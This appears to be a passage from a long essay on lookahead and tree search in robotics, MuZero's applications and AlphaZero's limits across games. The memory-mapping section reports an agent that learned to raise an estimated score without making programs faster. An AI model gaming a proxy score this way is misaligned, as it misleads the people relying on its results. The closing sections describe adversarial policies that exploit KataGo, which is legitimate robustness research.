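
| Part of the system | How far it reaches | Does it compare alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Larchenko and colleagues' policy | 1 second of commands | No |
| He and colleagues' policy | 2.1 seconds of commands and predicted video | It generates five bursts but doesn't compare their results |
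| He and colleagues' speed controller | 1.7 seconds along a fixed path | Yes, it compares speeds |
| GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo | 1 to 4 hand movements per review | It accepts, changes or rejects each proposal |
| Tree search over subgoals | A complete sequence of subgoals | Yes |

The speed controller from He et al. illustrates short-horizon control. A policy first sets the path the robot's joints should follow. The controller then works backward along the path to find which speeds would let the robot stay within its limits later on, and forward to choose the fastest allowed speed at each point. Similarly, a driver has to slow down early enough for a bend but doesn't need to think about the rest of the journey.

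Their policy is also a **world action model**, which predicts future camera images together with the robot's commands. In principle, a robot could search with such a model, as AlphaGo does with the rules of Go. The competition system made less use of the predictions. It generated five bursts of commands and either averaged them or picked the one most similar to the rest.

He and colleagues also describe Cosmos Policy, a related system that predicts actions, future states and expected rewards. These correspond to the policy, model and value function that MuZero uses in its search. One version uses data from its own attempts to refine its predictions, which it then uses to plan.

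A robot may not need to predict the future while it acts. He et al. cite an experiment on another world action model, Fast-WAM, in which leaving out video prediction during training reduced performance more than leaving it out when the robot acted. Learning to predict what will happen seems to improve the policy itself, so some of the benefit remains when the robot stops making predictions. Similarly, Hamrick et al. found that MuZero's search helped most during learning.

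Language models plan over larger steps. In Larchenko and colleagues' system, GPT-6 Astra sends one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper, and a simple controller moves the arm there in steps of a thirtieth of a second. The procedure the model wrote during practice covers the entire chore. *What Are Plans For?* (Agre and Chapman, 1989) distinguishes between plans that a machine executes exactly, as it would a program, and plans that are more like spoken instructions, which the listener has to interpret in the situation. GPT-6 Astra uses its notes in the second way, because it has to adapt them to a new room.

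A few robots do use tree search. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that searches over subgoals. One task is to put a sponge into a cabinet bin that already contains a clock, and then close the lid. The robot can push the clock aside, take it out or leave it where it is. In the human demonstrations, attempts usually succeeded if the demonstrator moved the clock first and usually failed otherwise. The choice affects what happens a step or two later, so looking that far ahead can help. On another task, inserting a plug, Monte Carlo tree search succeeded about as often as a search in a fixed order, but took less time.

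### Clearing a table

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) lists clearing food from a table into a fridge among the BEHAVIOR chores. A similar chore shows how planning and reacting are divided within one task. Suppose a dinner plate, a side plate and a bowl sit separately on a table, and a robot has to take them to a dishwasher in the next room.

| Decision | Lookahead needed |
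|---|---|
| How firmly to grip the bowl | Almost none, if the robot can sense slipping and tighten its grip |
| How to keep a stack balanced while moving | About a second, for example to slow down before a turn |
| Which item to carry first, if it carries them one at a time | None, because any order works |
| Whether to move a jug that stands in front of the bowl | One or two steps, because the jug blocks the arm |
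| Which item to put at the bottom of a stack | Two or three steps, because the other items have to rest on it |
| Whether to open the dishwasher before lifting the stack | Two steps, because the robot will arrive with its hands full |

Suppose a robot has to move a dinner plate, a side plate and a bowl to the dishwasher. Picking something up and putting it down takes 10 seconds, and a trip to the dishwasher and back takes 20. Carrying the items one at a time takes 90 seconds. A robot that plans ahead puts the side plate on the dinner plate, puts the bowl on top and carries everything at once, which takes 50 seconds. At 30 commands per second, this is about 1,500 commands, but the plan has only three steps.

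A robot that starts stacking without planning might put the side plate on the bowl, find that the dinner plate won't fit on top, and have to move the side plate again. This adds 10 seconds, so it still finishes well ahead of the robot that makes three trips. Poor foresight does little harm here because the robot can undo the mistake. It can't undo a fallen stack, so if the stack might fall, briefly planning what goes at the bottom is worth much more than 10 seconds.

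Grip and balance, the two most mechanical decisions, are likely to be the hardest for the robot. In Larchenko and colleagues' system, GPT-6 Astra had no sense of touch, so it had to judge from pictures and finger positions whether it was holding an object securely.

### Packing, assembly and cooking

Critics of the premise can point to everyday tasks whose steps depend more strongly on each other. A person who packs the small bags into a car boot first may find that the suitcase no longer fits. Someone assembling a shelf can fit a panel too early and cover the holes for the next screws. In both tasks, an early choice restricts later ones and takes work to undo.

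Cooking several dishes adds deadlines. Suppose porridge takes 12 minutes, eggs take 6 and toast takes 3, and everything should be ready together. A cook has to start the porridge at once, the eggs after 6 minutes and the toast after 9. Cooking them one after another, porridge first, would take 21 minutes and leave the porridge cold. The better schedule requires looking 12 minutes ahead, although it involves only three decisions.

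Robots often do badly on tasks of this kind, but this isn't always because they fail to plan. The *ZimaBlue* model packed identical lunches in only 6 percent of attempts. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), there were eight tasks that no system completed in a total of 56,700 episodes. Two of them, building a bridge and cooking at a controlled temperature, seem to need planning, but another, carrying a tray with loose balls on it, mainly needs balance. In the bridge task, no system reached even the first stage that earns points, so the result provides little evidence about how well the systems would have planned the rest.

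The Tower of Hanoi is a better test of planning because a player who ignores later moves will easily get stuck. *Beyond Actions* (2026) trained a robot model to predict its future targets as well as its movements. The model's success rate on a physical simulation of the puzzle rose from 5 to 29 percent. But the researchers class the puzzle as a test of coordination, and their method also improved every task that needed two arms. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better handling of the discs.

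*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports clearer failures of foresight in a simulated apartment, where a robot had to make breakfast without any demonstrations. The robot held the fridge door open with one arm, but from where it stood, the door blocked its other arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go to reach inside, the door swung shut. To get the bacon, it needed to account for the door and its own body before choosing where to stand. Instead, it kept adjusting the same movement after each failure, which didn't solve the problem.

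In another run, GPT-6 Astra was watching an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. Time kept passing in the apartment while it reasoned, so the burner went off about 90 seconds too late, after the egg had charred. A cook who expects to react slowly has to start early, which takes lookahead even for a single action. Better planning can add to the delay if it takes longer. On a real humanoid robot, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90 percent of each run reasoning, and one manipulation attempt took more than an hour.

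### Finding a way through an unfamiliar building

In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, the roboticist Gregory Stein uses the example of a fire alarm to make a related objection, that people do plan their way out of a building, but in steps much larger than footsteps. Stein is mainly interested in how a robot could plan like this in a building it has never seen, where it can't work out an exact route because it doesn't know where the walls are.

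Many robots deal with this by assuming that all unexplored space is empty. In a simulated university building, one such robot kept entering offices because they lay in the direction of its goal, and then had to come back out. A purely reactive robot might make the same kind of mistake, even if it could move around an office as well as Brooks's robots did.

Stein and colleagues gave the robot more abstract actions. In each action, the robot goes to one boundary between explored and unexplored space and looks for the goal beyond it. It either reaches the goal or has to choose another boundary. A learned model estimates how likely each action is to succeed, and the robot uses a tree search, similar to AlphaZero's, to find the order of boundaries to try that has the lowest expected cost.

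Suppose the exit is through either a nearby office door or a hallway further away, and the robot estimates a 10 percent chance for the office and 90 percent for the hallway. It would travel 50 metres to leave through the office, or 20 metres to find that the office is a dead end. For the hallway, it would travel 70 metres to leave or 60 metres to find a dead end.

- Trying the office first has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (20 + 70) = 86 metres.
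- Trying the hallway first has an expected cost of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × (60 + 50) = 74 metres.

The robot should therefore start with the hallway. A robot that assumes unexplored space is empty would compare only 50 metres with 70 and go into the office. With these distances, the office is the better first choice if the chance of finding the exit there is above 25 percent. The robot plans only two actions ahead, but its search covers more than 100 metres of walking. In Stein's simulation, the robot with learned estimates reached its goal much faster than the one that kept entering offices.

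### Does a short plan count as little planning?

Most household plans are short when measured in large steps. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 BEHAVIOR chores into 413 stages, two to nine per chore. A chore that takes nearly six minutes therefore has about four stages on average, and an agent that planned stage by stage would rarely need to look further ahead than people did in the board game studied by van Opheusden and colleagues. Many chores also allow some stages to be done in different orders.

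But counting stages is easy only after someone has found a useful way to divide up the task. Larchenko and colleagues took their stages from human descriptions of the demonstrations. Stein's boundaries work well for finding an exit, but as Stein says, they would be useless to a robot washing the dishes. People seem to switch effortlessly between such ways of describing a task. AlphaZero can't, because its search has to build every future position move by move.

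Controlling movement therefore needs little planning, and robots do well to look about a second ahead and correct themselves often. Familiar chores also generally need little planning once a robot or person has learned to do them in a sensible order. Other ordinary physical tasks need more, such as packing a tight space, coordinating several dishes or searching an unfamiliar building. An agent may need to look only a few steps ahead in these tasks, provided it chooses steps large enough for such a short plan to be useful.

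## How well does AlphaGo's method work outside board games?

AlphaZero searches using the exact rules of its games. Few other tasks come with such rules, which is why many researchers doubted that the method would be much use elsewhere.

### Early doubts

On 14 March 2016, during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Langford thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo's method would extend even to other board games, because programmers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search was unusually effective in Go. AlphaZero later settled that question by mastering chess and shogi.

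Langford's other doubt was about exploration. DeepMind's earlier programs for Atari video games did poorly on about a quarter of them. Langford guessed that the programs tried only small variations on what they already did, and so missed strategies that take a long time to work or give no reward along the way.

In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the features that make Go convenient for a program. The game involves no chance, both players see the whole position, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, games are short, and the final score is clear. A kitchen robot lacks these advantages, though its tasks may be short.

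Several researchers made similar points in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, said that simulators miss details of how surfaces behave when they touch, so a robot has to learn to screw on a bottle cap partly by practicing in the real world. A self-driving car also needs a more complicated goal than winning, because it has to balance arriving promptly against obeying the law and keeping other people safe.

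Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, largely agreed. He told VentureBeat in December 2018 that board games are fairly easy because the step from one state to the next is "very well-specified and easy to learn". The real world is much harder to model, he said, but an agent needs a model of it to plan.

### Planning with a learned model

A year later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero learns its own model from experience and uses it to search, so it doesn't need to be given the rules.

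Earlier programs with learned models usually tried to predict what the agent would see next, such as every pixel of a video game's screen. This takes a lot of computation, and most of the detail is irrelevant to the decision. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* makes the same point with the example of a person trying to leave a building, who needs to predict that a bathroom is probably a dead end but not what colour its tiles are.

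MuZero predicts only the reward for each action, the value of the resulting situation, and a policy for what to do next. It uses three networks.

1. The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last few screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state.
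3. The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

Suppose MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man and evaluates going left and then up. The dynamics network predicts 10 points for going left and none for going up, and the prediction network values the resulting situation at 200 points. Ignoring discounting, this path is worth 210 points. MuZero compares it with other paths using nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero, without predicting what the screen would look like.

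To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of a past game and feeds in the next five actions. After each action, it compares the predicted reward with the real reward, the predicted policy with the search's visit shares at that point, and the predicted value with how the game went from there. Training adjusts the networks to bring these predictions closer to their targets. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the agent is free to invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

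MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. Its learned model of Go also worked for much longer searches than those used in training. MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but it still played as well as a program with perfect rules when both had ten seconds.

MuZero also did well on 57 Atari games. Its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, and it beat the previous best program, which used no model, on 42 of the games. But search helped much less than in Go. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100, and MuZero already played well when it chose moves straight from its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate for Atari than for Go, and they think the policy had learned most of what search could add by the end of training.

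MuZero still relied on several of the conveniences on Karpathy's list. It searched without the exact rules, but it practised in an exact copy of each game. Its main Atari experiment used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Its model also predicts a single result for each action, so it does not represent chance. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker.

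### What is the search for?

MuZero made it possible to test the same search on very different tasks. Hamrick and colleagues used it for the most thorough controlled study of this kind, with eight tasks:

- the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero;
- Minipacman, a small maze game with ghosts;
- Sokoban;
- Go on a 9-by-9 board;
- three simulated bodies: a humanoid that has to stand, a two-legged "cheetah" that has to run, and Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing upright.

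Researchers trained versions of MuZero that used the full search for only some purposes. Versions that did not use it to produce learning targets looked one step ahead instead, and versions that did not use it to choose actions followed their policy.

All the scores are on a common scale, where 0 percent is the score of an untrained network and 100 percent is the score of the full MuZero. If an untrained network earned 100 points in a game and the full MuZero earned 1,100, a score of 567 would count as 46.7 percent.

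| What the agent used full search for | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Producing learning targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

The two uses of search in training raise the median by about 22 and 20 points separately and about 44 points together, so they seem to help in different ways. Search produces better targets because it compares the consequences of several actions, which gives the network more information than the result of one action would. It also leads the agent into better situations during training, and the network learns from those.

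In Sokoban, Go and the running cheetah, using search to produce learning targets helped more than using it to choose actions. The opposite was true in the other five tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, the agent did best when it used search only to choose actions during training.

Search in the final test adds about the last 10 points. This gain is small in most tasks, and only Acrobot and Go benefit strongly. Acrobot is a simulated physical task, so agents don't do well on every physical task without lookahead. In the version Hamrick and colleagues used, the agent receives no reward until the pendulum is nearly upright, and must swing it back and forth to build momentum. The humanoid and the cheetah get more frequent feedback.

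### How deep did the search have to be?

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree during training while keeping the number of simulations the same. They then tested the resulting policy without search.

Search depth made little difference in most of the tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents trained with two-step trees played reasonably well. Deeper trees still helped overall in those two games, and in Ms. Pac-Man and Acrobot, but made the agent worse in Minipacman.

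Each search evaluates positions with a network trained on earlier searches, so a position's value can reflect events much more than two steps away. The result therefore doesn't show that Go needs only two steps of lookahead. The small board also makes the task easier. The full program won 72 percent of its games against Pachi, which plays at a strong amateur level.

In another test, the researchers simplified the search itself. The agent balanced promising actions against untried ones only for its first move and followed its policy after that. This change removes most of what makes tree search sophisticated, but the agent lost strength only in Go.

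The number of simulations mattered more. Training with very few simulations hurt performance in every task, although two per move were enough to learn Ms. Pac-Man fairly well. Training with too many also hurt performance in many tasks.

More search during the final test did not reliably improve performance either. With Go excluded, agents using their usual amount of search did 7.4 percentage points better than agents using none. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget to 625 simulations, the median fell to 4.7 points below its level with the usual search. They suspected that errors in the learned model accumulated along the longer paths.

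### When a perfect simulator does not help

To test whether errors in the learned model were the only problem, Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the real game instead. The typical improvement was only about 2 percentage points. Scores in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator contained information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

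They then replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one level before going deeper. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a search of five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy without any search.

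The problem is in the value function, which learns mostly from situations that the agent gets into. A trained agent rarely makes moves to which its policy gives a low probability, so the value function gets little training on what follows them, and its estimates there can be very inaccurate.

Suppose one of five actions is good and the value function judges it correctly. The other four are bad, but each has a 20 percent chance of looking better than the good one because of an error. The chance that at least one of them does is

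**1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59**

so an agent that picks the highest value will make a bad move 59 percent of the time. A policy that usually picks the good action avoids this, because it never asks the value function about the others. A perfect simulator doesn't help, since it shows what position an action leads to but not how good that position is.

Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. The policy keeps the search close to familiar moves at first, but a longer search tries more unfamiliar ones and encounters more of the value function's errors. The worst-case limit on an agent's losses depends on the value function's largest error because the function can be accurate in the situations the agent normally encounters and still be far off elsewhere.

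### Unfamiliar mazes, levels and tasks

People often expect planning to be most useful in new situations, where habits no longer work. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and placing them in new ones.

Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that scores dropped sharply. Searching with the real game as the model helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Those scores still levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

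Hamrick and colleagues conclude from this that search can't make up for a policy and value function that don't work in new situations, however good the agent's model is. They also conclude that the agent may not need a model at all if its policy and value function do work there.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, got more encouraging results on a larger test. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen video games and tested them on new levels. For comparison, they built a version of MuZero without its model or search, which used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action directly from experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

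| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also learns to predict future images | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to predict its own future hidden states | 0.64 |

The second agent learned to make predictions but never planned with them. Learning to predict accounts for 0.09 of MuZero's advantage of 0.14, and planning adds the other 0.05. Learning to predict seems to improve how the network represents the game, much as learning to predict video helped a robot that no longer made predictions when it acted.

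The last two rows also count against the idea that a model needs to predict only rewards, values and policies. When Anand and colleagues reconstructed images from MuZero's hidden states, the images failed to show accurately where characters would be a few steps later. Training MuZero to predict more about the game corrected some of these errors. Hamrick and colleagues had found that predicting images made little difference, but most of their agents were trained and tested on the same task.

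New levels of a familiar game still share its rules and goal, so Anand and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and tested agents on tasks they had never practised.

| | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| After training on 10 tasks: success on those tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| Success on new tasks | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| After training on 45 tasks: success on those tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
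| Success on new tasks | 10.8% | 17.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning in both cases but still failed most of the new tasks, partly because the agent was not given the goal. An arm that has learned to push objects has to infer from the rewards that it should now open a drawer, and MuZero had access to only the last 15 frames. A planner given the goal might have done better. Anand and colleagues also suspected that the model had learned mainly what mattered for the training tasks.

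After some practice on the new tasks, MuZero succeeded 94.1 percent of the time in the smaller benchmark, compared with 80.1 percent for Q-learning. In the larger one, the two were nearly equal, at 76.7 and 78.1 percent. Planning therefore gave some advantage on new tasks, but the size of that advantage varied widely. Anand and colleagues did not measure how much of it required looking more than one step ahead, and they note that very shallow planning may have been enough.

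### Compressing YouTube videos

In 2022 MuZero moved from test environments to a commercial product. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues used it to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video (*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, 2022).

For every frame, the program picks a whole number from 0 to 255. A low number preserves more detail but uses more data, and the whole video has to stay within a size limit. A five-second clip at 30 frames per second has 150 frames, so there are about 10³⁶¹ ways to compress it, roughly the number of possible Go games of 150 moves.

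In video compression, data used on early frames is not available for later ones. In one test clip, the scene changed near the end. The standard software had used most of its data by then and had to compress the last frames heavily. MuZero had saved some data over the first 140 frames, so it could show the new scene in reasonable quality.

Video compression has no winner or loser, so Mandhane and colleagues made the program compete against its own average past performance on each training video. It gets a reward of 1 for beating that average and −1 for doing worse. An attempt that breaks the size limit loses to a past average that stayed within it. If both broke the limit, the one that exceeded it by less wins, and if both kept to it, the one with better quality wins. The average improves as the program does, which gives the program an opponent of roughly its own strength, as self-play does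 in Go.

Mandhane and colleagues also found that MuZero's usual three predictions were not enough for the program's search to work. The model had to learn to predict additional measurements of the compressed video. The best results on Procgen also required more than the usual three predictions.

On 3,062 test clips, the better of two versions reduced file size by an average of 6.28 percent at the same quality, and the other by 4.72 percent. Quality here was measured by differences between pixels. When it was measured by VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers notice, the better version saved only 1.88 percent. That version exceeded the size limit in 16 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for the standard software.

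DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4 percent on part of YouTube's live traffic. According to Fortune (2022), YouTube was soon using the system on most of its videos. Even a saving of a few percent matters because engineers had already been refining this kind of software for decades, and video makes up much of the world's internet traffic.

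Compression has to be fast, so MuZero does its planning during training so that the finished system can act without searching. It ran 200 simulations for every frame in training, but in the tests it used whichever setting its policy rated highest. It could still reserve data for a scene change because it had learned from search and had received statistics about the entire clip before it started.

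### Fitting programs into fast memory

Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied MuZero to managing memory on Google's AI chips. These chips have a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. Software called a compiler decides which data to keep in the fast memory, and when.

Suppose the fast memory has room for 10 megabytes. An 8-megabyte piece of data comes up first, and storing it there would save 2 microseconds. A 9-megabyte piece comes up soon after, needs the space at the same time, and would save 5 microseconds. A program that looks only at the current piece will store the first one and lose the larger saving.

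Wang and colleagues turned this into a game for one player, who goes through the data in order. Choosing exactly where and for how long to store each piece would have given the player about a trillion options at each step, so the researchers reduced them to three: copy the data into the fast memory, keep a copy that is already there, or leave the data in the slow memory. The games are still very long. A program can have 10,000 instructions, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to play.

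Two other features of Go were missing. Go has a quick and reliable score, but measuring the real speed of a solution could take tens of minutes, so the agent instead received an estimate of the time saved by each piece of data. Go players can also always finish the game, whereas an early choice here could leave the agent with no legal move thousands of steps later, and the agent had difficulty learning which choice had caused this. Wang and colleagues let it return to an earlier point from which it could still finish.

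Researchers trained a new agent for each of 60 programs, for up to 24 hours each. The agent produced a faster solution than Google's existing compiler for 33 of them. The best ran 87 percent faster, but the worst took about twice as long, and the average improvement was only 0.59 percent. Taking the better of the two solutions for each program raised the average to 4.05 percent. The higher figure is realistic for a company that can run both methods, but much of it comes from discarding the agent's slower solutions.

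Some of those failures occurred because the estimated score was a poor predictor of actual speed. Solutions with higher scores ran faster in the agent's three best cases, but in its three worst cases the score was only weakly related to speed, so the agent learned to raise the score without reliably making solutions faster.

### From matrix multiplication to formal proofs

Mathematics has more of the features that make Go convenient for AlphaGo's method. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, including whenever they run a neural network.

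The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving grows quickly with size, because a large matrix can be split into quarters again and again, and the method works at each level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, there are ten rounds of splitting, and the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. Strassen's method does require more additions.

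AlphaTensor treats the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. Each move adds one multiplication, and the game ends when the chosen multiplications are enough to produce the exact answer, so a shorter game gives a better method. The program rediscovered Strassen's method without being given it and found faster methods for several matrix sizes.

The search could stay close to AlphaZero's, but much else had to change. DeepMind (2022) lists a new type of network, a way to use the problem's symmetries, and a procedure for generating practice problems. Practice problems are easy to make because the program can start from the solution. It picks some multiplications at random and adds up their results, and the sum becomes a problem whose solution is those multiplications.

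Communications of the ACM judged the results more theoretical than practical at the time. But Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded speed on particular chips, and ActuIA reports that the resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 percent faster than common methods on the same hardware.

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used a method similar to AlphaGo's to write short sorting programs, adding one machine instruction at a time. Its reward depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it ran. Some of AlphaDev's routines for sorting a few items are now in a widely used C++ library.

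AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, looks for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof has no short list of legal moves, so a language model suggests possible next steps and a tree search explores them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal standard, though some solutions took up to three days. DeepMind first had to translate a very large number of problems from ordinary language into Lean to give AlphaProof enough to practise on.

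Google's AlphaChip, which arranges components on computer chips, is often discussed alongside these systems. It learned by trial and error without a tree search, so its results provide little evidence about the value of lookahead. The results are also disputed. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego reported that the method did not consistently beat older ones. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the step in which AlphaChip learns from earlier chip designs and had used too little computation.

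### Which conveniences were left?

Each of these projects kept some of what makes Go convenient and had to do without the rest.

| | Exact rules during search | Clear score | Cheap practice | Length of a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video compression | No, a learned model | Constructed from past performance | Yes | About 150 steps for a five-second clip |
| Memory allocation | No, a learned model | Only an estimate | Yes | Hundreds to thousands of steps |
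| AlphaTensor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tens of steps for small matrices |
| AlphaDev | Yes | Yes, from tests of correctness and speed | Yes | Tens of steps for short programs |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, a proof passes or fails | Yes, after translation | Varies |

Exact rules were the easiest convenience to give up, because MuZero can learn a good enough model if it gets enough practice. A clear score was harder to replace, as the memory project's failures show. All five still let a program try something millions of times without breaking anything, and none involved much chance or hidden information.

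These cases are therefore good evidence against Domingos's doubt that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, but only for problems that people can turn into a game on a computer. Much of the work was in doing that. Before the search began, engineers chose what would count as a move, reduced a trillion options to three, or invented an opponent where there was none.

We can infer much less from these projects about everyday physical tasks, where practice is slow and a robot can break things. Better models of the physical world may help, because a robot that could practise inside one would need fewer attempts in the real world. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress*, Hassabis found it "mindblowing" how well Google's video generator Veo 3 had learned intuitive physics. Yet in a later interview with CMSWire, when discussing how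 programs could keep learning, he said it remained to be seen whether techniques like AlphaZero's would scale to the "messy real world".

A realistic video model would also supply only part of what a search needs. It could show a robot what would happen if it pulled a plate from the bottom of a stack, but the robot would still need a value function to estimate how bad that outcome was, even in situations it had never been in. In the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, agents with a perfect simulator failed because they lacked a value function that worked in unfamiliar situations.

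## Does skill learned in one game carry over to other tasks?

AlphaGo's method has spread well beyond Go, but a network trained with it is usually good at only one task, even within a single family of board games.

### One network per game

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and Plaat notes that one trained on shogi can't play Go well.

AlphaZero's skill at one game doesn't carry over to another partly because each game has its own set of moves. In Silver and colleagues' design, the policy chooses from a fixed list, with 4,672 entries for chess, 11,259 for shogi and 362 for Go. A chess entry might be "move the piece on this square three squares diagonally", which has no counterpart in Go because stones don't move once placed.

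The networks have also learned different things, so matching up the lists wouldn't solve the problem. A chess network has to detect that a king is exposed or that a rook controls an open line, while a Go network has to estimate whether a group of stones can avoid capture, which depends on the empty points around it.

Researchers partly chose to train a separate network for each game. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 model that supports several board games within one framework. But a network that plays three games after practising all three may have learned each one separately. To show that skill carries over, researchers would have to check whether a network learns shogi faster if it already plays chess.

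### Smaller boards and unusual rules

Changing the board size is a milder test. Most Go networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every point on the board, so the same network can run on boards of different sizes.

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that builds on AlphaZero's method, trained on every square board from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19. *A new run of KataGo released*, an early announcement, describes it as extremely strong across that range but no match for specialised programs on the 9-by-9 board. When Wu later tried to map good openings for 9-by-9 Go, the standard network kept changing its assessments and refuting its own moves, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

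Wu therefore gave a copy of the network several more months of training on 9-by-9 games alone. It became much stronger on that board than the main networks, according to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*. KataGo still offered special networks for 9-by-9 boards and for boards larger than 19-by-19 in May 2026, according to the release notes in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. Skill from the full-sized board gave the small-board network a good start, but the network needed a lot of extra training to play its best.

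As in noughts and crosses, a search can use a new rule immediately, but a trained network can't. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the value network would still rate positions with more territory higher. The search would then choose moves that lead to losing positions whenever it stopped before the end of the game.

KataGo has trouble even with a rule it trained under. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an opponent to find KataGo's mistakes. It learned to set up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back, which the superko rule forbids. This opponent won 91 percent of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that ran 512 simulations per move,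 though 64 are enough for superhuman play.

KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. But the rule almost never affects who wins, so the network had few training games from which to learn when it does.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known weakness does not depend on an unusual rule. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by changing AlphaZero's training method in two ways. Their program, the attacker, played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

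The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass when passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

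The researchers trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training took. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

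Even enormous amounts of search did not prevent this:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats, and Elo ratings can't describe this cycle.

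People can also learn the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Ordinary games show how strange that result is. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites the news agency Yonhap as saying that the Go world would have considered even one win a success. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting territory, with no sign of the ring trick.

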